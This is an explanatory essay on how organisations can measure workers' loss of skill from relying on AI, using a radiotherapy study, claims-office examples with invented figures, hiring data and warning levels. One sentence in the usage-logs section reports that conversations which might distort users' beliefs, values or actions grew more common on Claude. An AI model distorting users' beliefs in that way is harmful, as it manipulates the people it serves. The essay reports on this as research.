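Few long-term studies have followed workers who use AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 people, including eight administrators, at a North American hospital system. The hospital had introduced an AI system that drafts radiotherapy plans, which must deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing healthy tissue. Planning became 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better, and one administrator asked, "If everything looks good,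 what exactly is the problem?"

By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans, said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. At a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI. They managed it but took longer than they used to.

The paper gives no times for this exercise, either for the workshop or for the period before the AI, so the exercise supports the dosimetrists' impression but cannot show how much speed they lost. Timing each dosimetrist on a plan before the installation would have made it far more informative. The researchers changed the system during the year by adding notes on who had made each planning decision and why, partly to discourage people from relying on the AI too much.

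Margondai and colleagues weigh the limited field evidence on deskilling by AI against a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way. The radiotherapy study adds detail about how a loss of skill might begin, but it doesn't change that balance much.

### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Self-reported confidence is easy to collect, but it can be a poor substitute for these measures because people may overestimate their accuracy. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4 to 95.7 per cent. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 47.8 per cent of answers were correct, and participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points.

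This was a small pilot with no comparison group. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left or joined between rounds. Participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, so the study shows how badly people can judge their answers but not whether they lost skill.

People can become more confident as their performance gets worse. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a study of people who discussed news with an AI, 27 per cent of participants reported getting better at detecting false stories while their measured performance declined. One likely reason is that people judge themselves by how well the work goes with the AI's help. The developers in METR's study similarly believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

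Confidence may also be too low. Some of the radiotherapy staff had begun to doubt themselves whenever they disagreed with the AI, and nobody tested whether their judgement had become worse. A marked rise or fall in confidence is a reason to run a test, but it should not go into the series as a measure of skill.

### What overrides, outages and usage logs can show

An organisation's software already records some relevant facts, such as how often staff override the AI. This rate depends on both the AI and the staff. Suppose the AI gets 10 per cent of claims wrong and claims handlers correct 80 per cent of its errors, so they override it on 8 per cent of claims. If they override it on only 2 per cent five years later, the AI's error rate may have dropped to 2.5 per cent while the handlers stayed as good at catching errors. Or the AI may still get 10 per cent wrong, and the handlers now catch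 only 20 per cent of its errors.

The override rate is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an independent reviewer has to check a random sample of claims, including those the handlers accepted, and work out what share of the errors the handlers caught.

Outages show what people do without the AI, and the organisation does not have to arrange them. During an outage, it can record how many cases staff finish and how many they get wrong. But most outages are short, and staff who expect the AI back within an hour may wait. Outages also become rarer as the AI improves, and a backup model can hide them.

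Usage logs can show early changes in behaviour as well as hours of practice. One dosimetrist in the radiotherapy study normally made three or four candidate plans by hand but often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. Planning software could count those attempts for every dosimetrist. A drop would show that people were practising less, but it would not prove that anyone had lost skill, since the AI's first plan may have been good enough.

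Logs record tasks and assisted output, not ability itself. Fan points out that even data from millions of AI conversations show neither $K_0$ nor $K_1$. Trends in logs are also hard to explain. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions became more common over a year of user feedback on Claude, particularly after May 2025. The increase coincided with new model releases, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

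### Perfect quarters at the claims office

The claims office shows how a series of good results can hide a loss. Its AI settles every claim on time for five years. The ten handlers who used to do the work by hand gradually leave, and the office replaces each with someone who has only worked with the AI. As before, the figures are invented.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled on time each quarter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
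| Handlers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Handlers who did the work before the AI | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Claims a day they can settle by hand | 200 | 120 | 20 |
| Time to train someone for manual work | 3 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| Time to revert, at 1,000 claims a day | 8 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| Backlog by then | 96,000 | 136,000 | 283,200 |
| Claims that now arrive each day | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
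| Time to revert at that volume | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The office can still hire eight people a month, and the remaining handlers are as fast as ever, but the time to revert at 1,000 claims a day doubles because fewer people are left to teach the recruits. By year 5, the recruits have to learn mostly from manuals and old files. Twelve months is less time than the Finnish accountants needed to relearn a single task.

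A manager would notice this from the third row, but not from the quarterly results or the headcount. The office could compile that row from personnel files in an afternoon.

Keeping separate results for people trained before and after the AI arrived also helps explain a falling test score. Suppose the older group gets 90 per cent of the anchor claims right without AI and the newer group gets 40. As newer staff replace older ones, the office average falls from 90 per cent to 70 and then 45, although nobody has forgotten anything. Refresher courses for the older handlers would not help. The office needs to teach its newer staff to settle claims by hand while the older ones are still there.

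### Junior posts

A shortage of people who know the work often begins years earlier, when an organisation stops hiring beginners. If it takes five years to become an expert, hiring fewer trainees today means having fewer experts in five years. The number of junior posts is therefore a possible leading indicator, and organisations already track it.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper, collects recent figures on employment and hiring. In June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Entry-level job advertisements on the website Indeed fell by 7.5 per cent in the year to May 2026, while senior ones rose by 14.7 per cent. But American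 employers planned to hire slightly more graduates in 2026, and the European Central Bank blames the weakness in the euro area on a cooling economy.

Catrinescu also models a firm in which beginners become experts only by doing work that the AI cannot do. The firm loses no output until 2032, and only 1.5 per cent by 2035. Over a similar period, its capacity to do the work that the AI cannot do falls by at least 41 per cent. The model depends on several assumptions, including one about how fast AI absorbs expert knowledge, which nobody has measured.

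In the model, junior headcount is lowest in 2027. Juniors' share of the workforce then rises from 58 to 66 per cent by 2035, as juniors with AI take over tasks from seniors. A firm should count the juniors who regularly do difficult work without AI, because if it counted only junior posts, it would think the problem was over.

### Warning levels

An organisation should decide in advance which result will make it act, and what it will do. A manager who sees a decline of three points a year can find a harmless explanation for each year's drop, but this is harder once the result falls below a level that the board agreed before the first test.

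The warning level has to leave enough time for the remedy to work. Suppose the claims office needs at least five people who can teach the manual work to the others, two such people leave each year, and training a replacement alongside the normal job takes a year. The warning level should then be seven, because two people will leave while their replacements are being trained. In the example, the office reaches seven after about 18 months.

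Test scores also vary by chance. At the payments company, 120 holdout tasks a year gave a standard error of 3.7 points. If the true share is 80 per cent, a warning level of 75 per cent would cause a false alarm about one year in eleven. If the company repeats the test with 120 new tasks before it acts, both results will fall below 75 per cent by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Requiring two low results would still detect a real fall to 70 per cent nearly four times out of five.

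### A possible point of no return

A warning level would matter much more if there were a point beyond which skill hardly comes back. *The enrichment paradox* predicts one, but the theory is untested. In its simulations, people keep most of their capability as long as the AI's ability stays below about 80 per cent of an expert's. On a scale from 0 to 1, human capability eventually settles at 0.59 when the AI's ability is at 85 per cent, and at 0.16 when it is at 90 per cent. The tipping point is around 85 per cent, though it moves between 82 and 92 per cent under other assumptions.

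The evidence behind the threshold is thin. The model's rates of forgetting for medicine, education, navigation and aviation each come from a single measured decline, so almost any curve would have fitted. One of those declines is the contested Polish result. For aviation, the model treats the failure of 38 per cent of pilots on certain tasks as a 38 per cent loss of capability, which is a different quantity. The model also fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries quite well, using internet adoption as the cause, but those scores cannot show what happens when a tool is taken away.

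In the paper's table, GPT-4 averaged 86 per cent on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law in March 2023, slightly above the threshold. If those tests were a good guide to performance at work, many professions would have been heading for collapse for over three years. Slow declines could still be consistent with the paper's model, because it predicts the level capability eventually reaches and some of its rates of forgetting are very low.

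A direct test would remove the AI from groups with different amounts of remaining skill and measure how quickly each recovers. Until someone runs this test, 85 per cent is not a usable warning level. The model also predicts that doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI would preserve much of the capability people otherwise lose. A company could test that on a few teams.

### Who keeps the records

A ten-year series of measurements will probably outlast several AI suppliers and the manager who started it. Neither a supplier nor the department under test should hold the only copy of the results.

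Staff have reasons to worry about who sees their results. In the radiotherapy study, only clinicians could see the log of who had made each planning decision. The researchers kept it from management and separate from performance data so that it would not be used for surveillance. That probably made people more candid, but managers who cannot see any results cannot respond to a decline. A reasonable compromise is for internal audit or an outside body to keep the individual results and give managers only group averages, although an average would still reveal the score of anyone who is the only expert left in an office.

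The record should include the test conditions, the AI version, when each participant joined, and their answers as well as their marks. An assessor in year 10 can then mark a few answers from year 0 alongside the new ones, without knowing which are which, to check whether the marking has become more lenient.
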